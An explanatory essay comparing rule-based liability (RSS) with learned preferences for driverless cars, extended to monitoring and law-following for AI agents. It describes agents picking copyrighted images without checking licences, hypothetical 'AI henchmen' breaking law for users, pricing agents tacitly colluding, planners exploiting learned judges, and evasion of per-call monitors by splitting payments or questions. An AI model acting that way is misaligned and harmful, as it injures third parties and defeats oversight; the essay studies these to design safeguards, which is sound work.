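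If a child runs at 10 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes steadily to a stop can pass the test only by approaching at less than 20 kilometres an hour, and more slowly still once its response time is included. Waymo's car was doing about 27, so the rule would have required it to be going slower before the child appeared, which would have softened or prevented the impact. NHTSA is likewise asking whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

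## Comparing liability rules with learned moral preferences

Researchers have applied preference learning both to life-and-death dilemmas and to everyday driving, and it has a much better case in everyday driving.

### Voting on who should survive

In June 2016, researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes will kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site varied nine factors, including the size of each group, the characters' age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. These factors varied independently enough for the researchers to estimate the effect of each one.

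The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. They had weaker preferences for sparing women and people of higher status. About 490,000 visitors answered questions about their own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

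Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the site's data into a program that makes decisions. It works in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. They used 18.3 million, from 1.3 million visitors, and described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims of each type and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.
2. Fit a set of weights for each voter, showing how much each feature matters to that person.
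3. Average the weights over all voters, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million separate models.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest.

If $\beta$ is a voter's list of weights, and $x$ and $z$ are the features of two outcomes, the model predicts that the voter prefers $x$ with probability

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\bigl(\beta \cdot (x - z)\bigr),$$

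where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in this model, the outcome with the highest score would at least tie for first place under any voting rule that meets mild conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and must never penalise an outcome for gaining support. Nobody therefore has to choose between the many voting rules in use.

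The averaging in step 3 can still change the result. Suppose two voters prefer outcome A by 1 unit and a third prefers B by 3. Under the model, each of the first two has an 84 per cent chance of choosing A and the third has almost none, so a voter picked at random would choose A 56 per cent of the time. But B's average score is a third of a unit higher, because one strong preference outweighs two milder ones.

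In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a vote based on the separate models 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure only the error that averaging adds. The separate models may also be poor, since each is based on about 14 comparisons. In tests with simulated voters, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 did so 92.4 per cent of the time. None of these tests shows that the winning outcome is morally right.

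### Learning everyday driving from comparisons

Drivers constantly choose between acceptable manoeuvres and rarely have to choose whom to harm. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) justifies training planners on comparisons on the grounds that several paths are often feasible and the planner must pick the more appropriate one. Most of the methods it covers adjust the planner directly, without a separate reward model, and their success depends heavily on how well the pairs chosen for comparison reflect what people want.

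In *VL-DPO* (2026), a planner first imitates the path that people rated best in each scene. It then learns from comparisons between paths, made either by people or by a vision-language model.

| Training | Score from human ratings (higher is better) | Average displacement error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's comparisons only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation, then human comparisons | 8.01 | 2.67 |
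| Imitation, then model's comparisons | 8.16 | 2.88 |

The planner trained with the model's comparisons was rated best, but the model supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene and people supplied 3, so the experiment doesn't show that the model is a better judge. The results show that comparisons work best when added to imitation, since the planner trained on the model's comparisons alone did worst on both measures.

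*DriveCritic* (2025) provides evidence about how far people agree when choosing between a human driver's path and an alternative. Judges preferred the human path in 608 of 663 pairs (91.7 per cent) when the choice involved a trade-off between keeping to the lane and making progress, but in 304 of 503 (60.4 per cent) when the paths differed only in progress. The researchers then trained a vision-language model to make the same kind of judgement, starting with 1,100 of their pairs.

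Other work tries to learn more from each judgement or to suit individual passengers. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) learns from each path separately, because strict pairing can leave useful paths out of the training data. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tunes a planner to different driving styles, and adds an imitation term to the training so that the planner keeps its original abilities.

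### One collision, two answers

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when five people step out against a red signal 15 metres ahead. Even if it responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it will hit them at about 10 m/s (37 km/h). It could swerve to the other side of a traffic island, but one person is crossing there on green.

Under RSS, the ego vehicle must brake and must not swerve. The five stepped out too late for it to stop, so it is not responsible for hitting them. If it swerved and hit the sixth, it would be responsible, because that would be a separate accident.

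The voting system's answer depends on its weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each death subtracts 1 from an option's score and that killing someone who is crossing legally subtracts another 1.5. Braking in a straight line then scores −5 and swerving scores −2.5, so the model predicts that 99 per cent of voters would want the car to swerve. If only two people had stepped out, braking in a straight line would score −2, and the car would do that instead.

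The argument for swerving is that four more people might live, and that crossing on red hardly deserves death. RSS would give the same answer even if fifty people had stepped out. Many people would accept the swerve, even if it meant some harm to themselves. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) asked participants to program their own car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

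This qualification matters because visitors to the Moral Machine knew for certain who would die. Awad and colleagues call that technologically unrealistic, and *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, criticises the expectations such dilemmas create. In the example, some of the five might jump clear or survive the impact, and swerving would leave the tyres less grip for braking. The sixth person also relied on a green signal, which gives them a claim that the numbers don't reflect. For a car with half a second and imperfect sensors, braking in a straight line seems the better policy. RSS also forbids swerving into an empty parked car, which this argument does not justify.

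The two approaches conflict less than this example suggests. Noothigattu and colleagues intend their vote only for cases where no technical solution remains and no legal constraint determines the choice. If the law adopted the RSS ban, the car would brake and there would be no vote. Shashua accepts that society could add an exception to RSS.

### How the approaches compare in use

The clearest advantage of a rule is that engineers can prove things about it, for example that a car keeping the RSS distance will not run into the lorry ahead if the assumptions hold. A planner such as the one in *VL-DPO* can get a better average rating and still crash in the next scene. The theorem behind the voting system is sound, but it guarantees only that the chosen outcome would win the modelled vote.

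Rules do worse in situations their writers did not foresee, such as floodwater, which the RSS distances do not cover. People shown two clips of a flooded road would probably prefer the one where the car stops, and a planner trained on such clips might generalise to other hazards. But a learned system produces an answer even when it has no basis for one. The Moral Machine's features cover passengers and pedestrians, so the voting system has no weight for a cyclist. If a program forced the cyclist into one of the existing categories, the system would still produce a score.

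The best way to specify trade-offs between risk and delay depends largely on whether people can see the risk. Passengers can judge how long a car should wait behind a delivery van before edging round it, and no formula is likely to capture this well. Following distance is harder to judge. Someone who compares clips of one car following 15 metres behind a lorry and another following at 50 will see no crash in either, and may prefer the car that makes better progress. Short clips seldom show rare dangers, so a regulator working from crash data is better placed to set the minimum gap.

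Awad and colleagues found that people in poorer countries, and in those with a weaker rule of law, were more willing to spare pedestrians who cross on red. They also sorted 130 countries into three clusters, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, than in the "Southern" one, which includes Latin America. A single average hides these differences and gives more weight to places where the website was popular, since the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. RSS ignores a victim's age, but a country where crossing on red is normal might reasonably want cars to approach crossings more slowly than RSS requires.

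Both approaches have loopholes. A planner rewarded for speed could accelerate towards the lorry until the gap reached 78 metres, let the checker brake, and repeat. This is legal under RSS but unpleasant for passengers and the driver behind. A planner trained on a vision-language model's judgements could learn to produce paths that the model overrates. An engineer can find the loophole in the rule by reading it, and close it by limiting acceleration near the threshold. To find the flaw in the learned judge, engineers have to search for paths that the model and people rate differently.

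After a crash, an investigator can check the car's log against RSS. If the car was too close to the lorry, the investigator can see whether it braked soon and hard enough. A preference-tuned planner's log might show only that one path scored higher than the others. The voting system is easier to interpret because its score is a sum of weights, but a company might have to tell a victim's family that the car hit him partly because he was old.

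Suppose officials decide after an accident that cars should pass schools more slowly. Under RSS, they can lower the speed that counts as reasonable there, and engineers can calculate the effect on stopping distances. To change a learned planner, developers must collect new comparisons of driving near schools, retrain the planner, and check that its behaviour elsewhere has not changed. Awad and colleagues also warn that people's views may change once driverless cars start to kill identifiable people. Developers could detect such a change by collecting new comparisons, whereas a rule stays the same until someone amends it.

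### A fixed safety limit with learned responsibility

A compromise is to fix the safety requirement and learn how road users share the work of meeting it. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines $h$ as the closest two cars would come in the next second if both held their speed and direction, minus a minimum distance. The lower $h$ is, the more slowly the cars may let it fall, and at zero they must not let it fall at all.

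Suppose that, to obey this limit, two cars must together slow the fall of $h$ by an amount $D$. Car $i$ must contribute

$$p_i \ge \frac{D}{2} + \gamma_i, \qquad \text{with} \quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \ge 0.$$

The number $\gamma_i$ is learned. If $D$ is 2 metres per second, $\gamma$ might be 0.6 for the rear car and −0.6 for the front one. The rear car must then contribute at least 1.6 and the front car at least 0.4. Whatever the split, these minimums add up to 2, so the limit holds if each car contributes at least its minimum.

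A neural network learned the responsibility values $\gamma$ from recordings of drivers in Boston. It gave more responsibility to the car behind than to the car in front, and more to a car waiting at a junction than to one already crossing. Recordings alone cannot determine these values, because a driver may slow down out of duty or because they want to go slower. Cosner and colleagues therefore favour the highest responsibility that fits what the drivers did.

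The method was tested as a filter on a learned driving model that had been made reckless by adding 1 m/s² to its acceleration. The table compares the method with an equal split and with a worst-case rule, which assumes other drivers may do anything physically possible.

| Measure | Worst-case rule | Equal split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving that breaks the constraint | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
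| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The learned split matched the worst-case rule on safety and covered 6 per cent more distance. But there were only 120 simulated runs, and the safety percentages correspond to one run and three runs, so its safety advantage over an equal split could be due to chance.

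The guarantee also holds only if every driver contributes the learned share, which the drivers never agreed to do. Training penalises the network if the values of $\gamma$ add up to less than zero but doesn't rule this out, so they may not always cover the whole requirement. The network learns how Boston drivers share responsibility, which may not be how they should share it. If they habitually expect cyclists to get out of the way, a network trained on their interactions with cyclists could learn that as a norm.

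Cosner and colleagues also used the method to analyse crashes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of another car, which kept accelerating. They considered the turning driver irresponsible but the driver who kept accelerating "ultimately culpable", much as a main-road driver who fails to brake may be to blame in Mobileye's analysis of RSS. They admit that this interpretation is subjective.

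Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, predict a range of possible allocations, because two drivers who reach a junction together may settle the matter either way. Each driver has a preferred acceleration, and responsibility means willingness to depart from it. A higher $\gamma$ now means less responsibility, the reverse of the 2023 convention. In simplified form, the model chooses the changes in acceleration $a_1$ and $a_2$ that minimise

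$$\gamma_1 a_1^2 + \gamma_2 a_2^2$$

while keeping the cars safe. If the two must slow by 3 m/s² between them, with $\gamma_1 = 0.8$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.2$, the first car slows by 0.6 and the second by 2.4.

No recording contains the true allocation of responsibility, so Remy and colleagues tested how well the model predicts movement, using five minutes of traffic at one junction. Over one second, its average error was between 0.18 and 0.22 metres, depending on the version, compared with 0.41 metres when assuming that every driver did as they preferred. A similar network that predicted acceleration directly, without representing responsibility, had an error of 0.14 metres. Responsibility is therefore a useful way to interpret the traffic, but the experiment does not show that drivers reason this way. Two versions of the model tended to give everyone equal responsibility, because most cars in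 the data were travelling at a steady speed.

*CARGO* uses responsibility during training to set how much each car must reduce its risk. In simulated merging onto a busy motorway, crashes occurred in 4.67 per cent of runs, compared with 10.67 per cent for the best earlier method. All the merging cars got onto the motorway without a crash in 31 per cent of runs, compared with 18.67 per cent for the earlier method. Dividing responsibility equally raised the crash rate only to 6.67 per cent, but it cut average speed from 22 to 14 metres per second and the share of runs in which all the cars merged safely to 13 per cent. Most of the benefit of assigning responsibility therefore came from not slowing down cars that posed little danger. *CARGO*'s safety limits apply to estimated average costs, so they offer less protection against a single rare crash than a fixed limit on distance.

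### Whether preferences are the right target

The 2019 philosophical critique *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* rejects the idea that a survey can make a machine moral. It argues that answers to the Moral Machine survey presumably reflect a region's culture, while the designers of a moral machine would want to know whether that culture is moral. If people in a region were biased against an ethnic group, cars that followed their answers would be too. Designers could leave ethnicity out of the questions, but that would itself be an ethical choice, and the results would no longer describe the culture accurately.

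Calling the result utility maximisation doesn't help either. A program can assign numbers called "utilities" to outcomes so that preferred ones score higher, but utilitarian philosophers want to maximise the total net utility of everyone affected. If most voters mildly prefer to spare executives, an executive's survival gets a higher score without making anyone's life go better. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a related problem with using moral dilemmas to test machines, which is that it is unclear how anyone could know the favoured decision is moral.

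Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, but cars must be programmed anyway, so an approximation that society accepts may be the best available. They also cite the argument that combining many people's views could be morally better than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. However, only random mistakes cancel out, so if people share a bias towards the rich, the combined view will keep it.

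A better reply is to change who votes and what they vote on. Some of the same researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the subject and would be affected by the results. Many answered up to 100 questions comparing the organisations, and the resulting models predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

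Other researchers give surveys a smaller role. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a comparison of virtual-reality and written dilemmas, treats survey results as a contribution to public debate, not a blueprint for cars. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* compares Moral Machine answers with ethical theories and ignores sex, fitness and social status because the theories it uses give them no weight. In this approach, theory limits which preferences count, much as a liability rule limits which manoeuvres a planner may choose.

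The criticism is strongest when people are choosing victims and much weaker when they are choosing between gentle and abrupt braking, where passengers' preferences are most of what matters.

### The moral choices inside the rules

Shashua describes RSS as "math not morals". That is true of the calculation a car performs on the road, which doesn't compare the value of people's lives, but the rules behind it depend on moral decisions. The ban on causing a second accident is a moral position that many Moral Machine visitors would reject. The half-second response time expected of every pedestrian, including children, is also a moral position, as is any decision to rank lane-keeping above progress.

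Setting any such number means weighing harm against delay, as in Hand's formula, even if nobody states the trade-off. Suppose a lower speed limit past parked cars delays each driver by six seconds and prevents one serious injury in ten million trips. Drivers then lose about 16,700 hours in total for each injury prevented. A regulator deciding whether to adopt the limit must judge whether preventing the injury is worth that much of other people's time.

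Rules therefore still depend on moral preferences, but they change when and how people apply them. Officials can debate a speed or a response time in public before any crash, without knowing who will be hurt, and a court can later read what they decided. Surveys could inform that debate, and Awad and colleagues hope that theirs will encourage governments to hold public consultations. Officials need not follow the majority, however. In Germany, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry ruled out any distinction by age in unavoidable accidents, despite the strong public preference for saving children. Awad and colleagues warn that governments taking this position will have to explain it, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

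## Applying liability rules to agents that do not drive

RSS has attracted interest outside the car industry because it seems to show that engineers can prove something useful about a machine operating in a disorderly world. David Manheim made this case in September 2024 in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He was defending a research programme that had already met considerable scepticism. The LessWrong user bgold (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, traces the programme to a proposal that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published in September 2023, and says a larger group set out a broader version, Guaranteed Safe AI, in May 2024. Engineers following this approach write down a model of the world and a safety requirement, then verify that the AI meets the requirement in that model.

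### The debate over provably safe cars

People call a driver safe for driving carefully, even though someone else could still crash into them. Manheim concludes that safety among many agents means guaranteeing that an agent's own behaviour does not cause harm. He would build this guarantee in layers. The car's software would run on a small operating system that engineers have proved free of certain bugs, and a checker would keep the learned planner within the RSS rules. Nobody can prove that a sensor is always right, so engineers would estimate how often the sensors fail and include that rate in the final bound on risk.

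Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, commented that this approach works well for known hazards, but that a car must also notice when it meets something new, which he thinks nobody can guarantee. He also doubted that a car could predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos or people riding newly invented vehicles, and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed in general but thought this did not affect the narrower goal of not causing accidents. That reply is only partly convincing, because a car that fails to recognise someone on an unfamiliar kind of scooter cannot keep a safe distance from them, and would be responsible for hitting them.

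Another commenter objected that RSS's proofs apply only to a very simplified world. The essay had originally claimed that if everyone followed the rules, cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. The commenter pointed out that a car might also misjudge its braking on a slippery road. He also said that RSS ignores pedestrians. Manheim showed that it does not, but the commenter replied that the RSS paper assumes pedestrians follow the rules too.

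Manheim then changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, lightning and meteors. At Dietterich's suggestion, he also added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title. The corrected claim is still too strong, because on unexpected ice a car may brake more gently than RSS requires and so be responsible for a collision even though every sensor worked. Manheim leaves slippery roads to ordinary engineering analysis, which is reasonable, but much of the safety case then depends on that analysis rather than the proof.

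Dietterich proposed judging progress by how far researchers can shrink their assumptions. By that measure, driving is an unusually easy place to start.

### What driving supplies

The table compares a car with two hypothetical agents on five features that help make RSS workable. Both agents work for the same company. One maintains the company's website and writes the code, and the other pays the company's invoices. Both are language models that act by calling tools, which are programs that do a particular job, such as sending a payment.

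| Feature of driving | Agent that writes software | Agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions: steer, brake, accelerate | Almost unlimited, since code can do anything the computer can | Few, if it can act only through payment tools |
| Known physics | Exact for small programs, but effects on other systems are hard to predict | Balances follow simple arithmetic, but fraudsters adapt |
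| A safe stop | Yes, if changes wait in a test copy, but not halfway through altering a live database | Usually, because a late payment tends to do less harm than a wrong one |
| Settled law on fault | Fairly clear on licences and hacking, less so on careless code | Detailed on fraud and on who may authorise what |
| Visible harm | A security hole may go unnoticed for years | The accounts show every payment, but not whether the invoice was genuine |

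The invoice agent is closer to a car on most of these features, so liability rules should suit it better. For both agents, designers can also create some of the conditions that the rules need, because a company has more control over an agent's working environment than a carmaker has over the roads. The company can take away a tool, hold payments for a day so that staff can reverse them, or make the coding agent work on a copy of the website.

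Stopping safely is harder when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to rebook it, and a checker then blocks the new booking. The agent has broken no rule, but the customer has no flight. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a similar problem, so the agent needs a way to finish safely as well as a way to stop.

### Checking each tool call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, address this problem with a system that checks an agent's plan before it starts and each tool call as it happens. One of their examples is an airline that lets its agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

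$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists k \in \text{CheckUnflown}:\;\; k \prec c \,\wedge\, k.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \,\wedge\, k.\text{result} = \text{true}.$$

This means that before every cancellation $c$ there must be a check $k$ on the same reservation, and the check must have found no flown flights. Another rule requires the amount of a refund to come from the reservation record, so the agent cannot simply make up a figure. The system works in four steps:

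1. A language model drafts the rules from the airline's written policy and the descriptions of the tools. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add whatever is missing.
2. For each task, the agent writes a plan with steps and conditions. A program verifier called Dafny checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.
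3. If the plan fails, the agent repairs it and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the system uses the best partly verified plan.
4. While the agent works, a runtime monitor compares each proposed call with the record so far and blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan for another way forward.

In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked it, and cancel if that was within 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because the plan never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown. A monitor alone would find the mistake only when the agent tried to cancel, by which time it might already have taken other steps.

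He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. It never broke a rule, while the other methods complied in at most 93 per cent of cases. On average, it also completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best of the other methods. The monitor ensures perfect compliance by blocking any call that would break the rules used for scoring, so this result does not show that the rules capture everything in the airline's policy. The completion rate is more informative, because a checker that blocked every call would also comply perfectly but complete no tasks.

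Other groups have built similar systems. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the rules while the model is generating its next call, and also reports 100 per cent compliance. *MENTOR* (2026) takes its rules from procedure manuals. It blocks unsafe calls and also advises the agent on what to do next.

Most agents in use have simpler protection. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a typical rule checks only the pending call, for example to refuse any payment above $1,000. An agent could still send a fraudster $9,000 in ten payments of $900. A temporal rule limiting the total to $5,000 a day would stop the sixth payment. The paper proposes using an existing temporal logic and monitor for such rules, but warns that they need a trustworthy record of where the agent's data came from. A rule can also fail if the agent misreads an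 invoice, much as a driving rule can fail if the car misjudges a distance.

A checker must also be able to analyse the actions it checks. A payment has an amount, a recipient and a few other fields, so a program can inspect all of it. A tool that runs any command the agent writes is much harder to check, because the command might do almost anything. The checker could reject whatever it cannot analyse, but it would then block a lot of useful commands.

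### Asking the agent to follow the law

Company policies cover only a small part of what the law requires. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that designers don't need to translate the rest into formulas, because language models can already read and reason about statutes in ordinary language. They want agents to be loyal to their users only within the law. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that break the law for their users whenever they expect to get away with it. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on agents without giving them any rights.

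The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues covers far more situations than a set of formulas could, but it depends on the agent's judgement. If the law is unclear, the agent might predict how a court would rule, ignoring the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. This approach is limited because some rules that bind governments never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent at once, so they suggest giving such cases to randomly chosen panels of judges. Many laws also depend on what someone intended or knew, a difficulty RSS avoids by using only positions, speeds and priorities.

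In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, one reader argued that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that simply pursued their objectives. This reply is persuasive when an agent's user and other people want different things. An agent trained to please the company that owns it may have little reason to treat the company's suppliers fairly, but the law protects them too.

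*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the law could impose duties on agents without making them legal persons, and whether the idea is technically feasible. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) supports the proposal but calls law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a wider field that draws on legal methods of interpretation and legal relationships as well as rules. Under the law of agency, for example, a financial assistant would act only within the authority its user gave it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions were unclear. A checker could enforce a spending limit, but it would have difficulty recognising a conflict of interest. Kolt and colleagues call the law a "lower bound" because it does not address many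 moral questions. They add that strict obedience to the law can be unjust, and that someone must decide which country's law applies when the user, the agent's servers and the people affected are in different places.

Tests suggest that agents often ignore the law unless someone reminds them of it. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked 11 models to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and presentations. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were copyrighted, and the agent could read a file to find out which. The table gives the percentage of runs in which three of the models, and people doing the same tasks, chose a copyrighted picture.

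| | Ordinary request | Reminder to respect copyright | User in a hurry who dismisses licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 66% |
| People | 36% | 2% | 48% |

A random choice of a single picture would be copyrighted half the time, so the agents did little better than chance without a reminder. Claude and GPT-5.2 chose fewer copyrighted pictures when the user told them not to worry about licences than when the user did not mention licences at all. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may prompt the models to comply.

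In *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the best of seven models acted lawfully in 55 per cent of runs on tasks involving EU law. Adding the text of the relevant law to its instructions, with an order to comply, made little difference. A reminder may have worked better in the copyright tests because the agent only had to look up one fact, whereas an agent given a statute has to work out how it applies. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may do better.

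### Helping someone else cause harm

An agent that explains how to make a biological weapon has not caused an attack in the RSS sense, because it was not part of any collision and no rule about distance applies to it. Negligence law might also excuse it, because an attacker's deliberate act usually breaks the chain of causation. A rule that prohibits only causing harm would therefore permit one of the most dangerous things an agent could do.

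Manheim raises this case himself. He suggests a separate duty modelled on the criminal law against giving material help to an attack. He admits that this duty would be hard to formalise, but notes that it would not require a model of how a new germ affects the human body. The agent would need to refuse many harmless requests to avoid granting a few dangerous ones.

Hand's formula for negligence gives a rough idea of when a filter is worthwhile. Suppose ten million people ask about a dangerous subject, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter stops nine of the ten but also refuses 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. If each wrong refusal costs an honest person $20 in lost time, the total cost is $2 million, or about $222,000 for each attacker stopped. That cost is small if the subject is weapons that could kill thousands, but far too high if it is lock picking.

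The duty also has to work when the agent doesn't know the person's purpose. A driverless car can detect a pedestrian stepping into the road, but an agent cannot observe why someone is asking a question. Criminal law usually punishes helpers only if they knew or intended what would follow, so a rule based on the content of the answer would be stricter than the law for people.

A rule for a later step may be easier to write. An attacker who needs artificial DNA has to order it, and Manheim suggests guaranteeing that someone screens every order for possible misuse. This rule has the same form as the airline's, since it allows an order only if an earlier check cleared it. The proof would show that the screening took place, but not that it recognised every dangerous sequence.

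Human law offers less guidance when an agent does something that people cannot do, such as copying itself to another computer. Manheim expects that designers will need new rules for such cases and will have to define safety before they can prove anything about it.

### Failing to act

RSS mostly tells a car what it must not do, but the duty to take evasive action can make it responsible for doing nothing. Other agents need duties of this kind too. Suppose the coding agent is correcting a spelling mistake and notices that anyone can read the customers' card numbers. It did not create the fault, but an employee who noticed it would have to tell someone. A temporal-logic rule could require the agent to report any security hole within an hour of finding it:

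$$G\bigl(\text{finds hole} \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,1\,\text{h}]}\,\text{reports it}\bigr).$$

A monitor that blocks forbidden actions cannot stop an agent from neglecting a duty to act. If a rule requires the agent to report a security hole within an hour of finding it, the monitor can detect a breach only after the hour has passed. The agent could also comply by never looking for holes, or by failing to recognise one. Checking the agent's plan in advance helps only with duties that designers can foresee, such as sending a customer a receipt after a refund.

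Designers can sometimes require an agent to take a step it tends to neglect before it may take a later one. Hui and colleagues examined 100 of the copyright violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never read the file that gave the picture's copyright status. In about 25 others, it had read the file but assumed that the user had permission or lost track of what it had read. A checker could refuse any picture unless the agent had read the file and found the picture to be in the public domain. This would have prevented every violation in the standard test, and the agents could still have finished because every task had a lawful solution. In another version of the test, the researchers removed the copyright information, so the same checker would have rejected every picture, including the lawful ones.

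### Harm spread over many agents

The RSS proof works because a collision involves particular vehicles, which the rules can handle in pairs. Some harms can't be traced to pairs of agents. Suppose fifty shops use agents to set prices, and each agent learns that cutting its price only leads the others to cut theirs. Prices then stay high without any agreement between the agents. Competition law mainly forbids agreements, so each agent may be acting lawfully. Kolt and colleagues hope that law-abiding agents would be less likely to collude, but concede that this works only if the law covers the conduct.

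Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen even though every part of a system works as intended. They describe a program that chose which American patients would receive extra care, using the cost of each patient's treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illness, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The program could have passed a check against its specification, because the fault was in the specification itself.

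Kroll and colleagues conclude that engineers must look for dangers in the whole system, including the organisations that run it. A rule for the whole system is also sometimes easier to write than one for each agent. If thousands of trading agents all sell because prices are falling, it is hard to say which went too far, but a stock exchange can stop trading once prices fall by a set amount.

Enabling harm is especially difficult to prevent when several agents each provide part of the help. Someone could divide a question about a weapon into ten harmless-looking parts and send each to a different company's agent. No agent would see enough of the question to have a reason to refuse. The companies could detect the pattern only by sharing records of what people ask, which would considerably reduce users' privacy.

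### Making the developer pay

The rules discussed so far specify how an agent should behave. A government can instead make the developer pay for harm the agent causes. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some legal scholars would hold an agent's developer, deployer or user liable for the legal wrongs the agent commits. Kolt and colleagues treat such liability laws as separate from designing agents to obey the law, and think both are needed.

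A developer could be liable under such a law even if its agent broke none of its own rules. Suppose the company asks its coding agent to test how much traffic the website can handle, and the agent sends so many requests that it disables another business on the same server. A checker might have no rule against this, but the other business has lost money. An agent can also break its rules without anyone paying, for example if it uses a copyrighted photograph and the photographer never finds out.

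Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent harms that no rule-writer foresaw, but that reason is weaker when the harm is hard to detect or trace. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an AI henchman would still have reason to avoid wrongs that others could easily trace to its user, but not other wrongs. Governments and their officials are also often immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore treat liability as a complement to law-following agents and, for particularly sensitive government work, would require proof that an agent follows the law before it is deployed.

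Courts may need rules for agents to decide who pays for harm. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable only if an employee committed a wrong, so applying the same principle to an AI agent requires a standard for the agent's conduct. Formal rules could supply that standard, as RSS would for cars. But if developers could escape liability by showing that their agents had followed rules the developers wrote, they would have an incentive to write weak ones. Someone other than the developer would therefore need to approve the rules, just as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in RSS.
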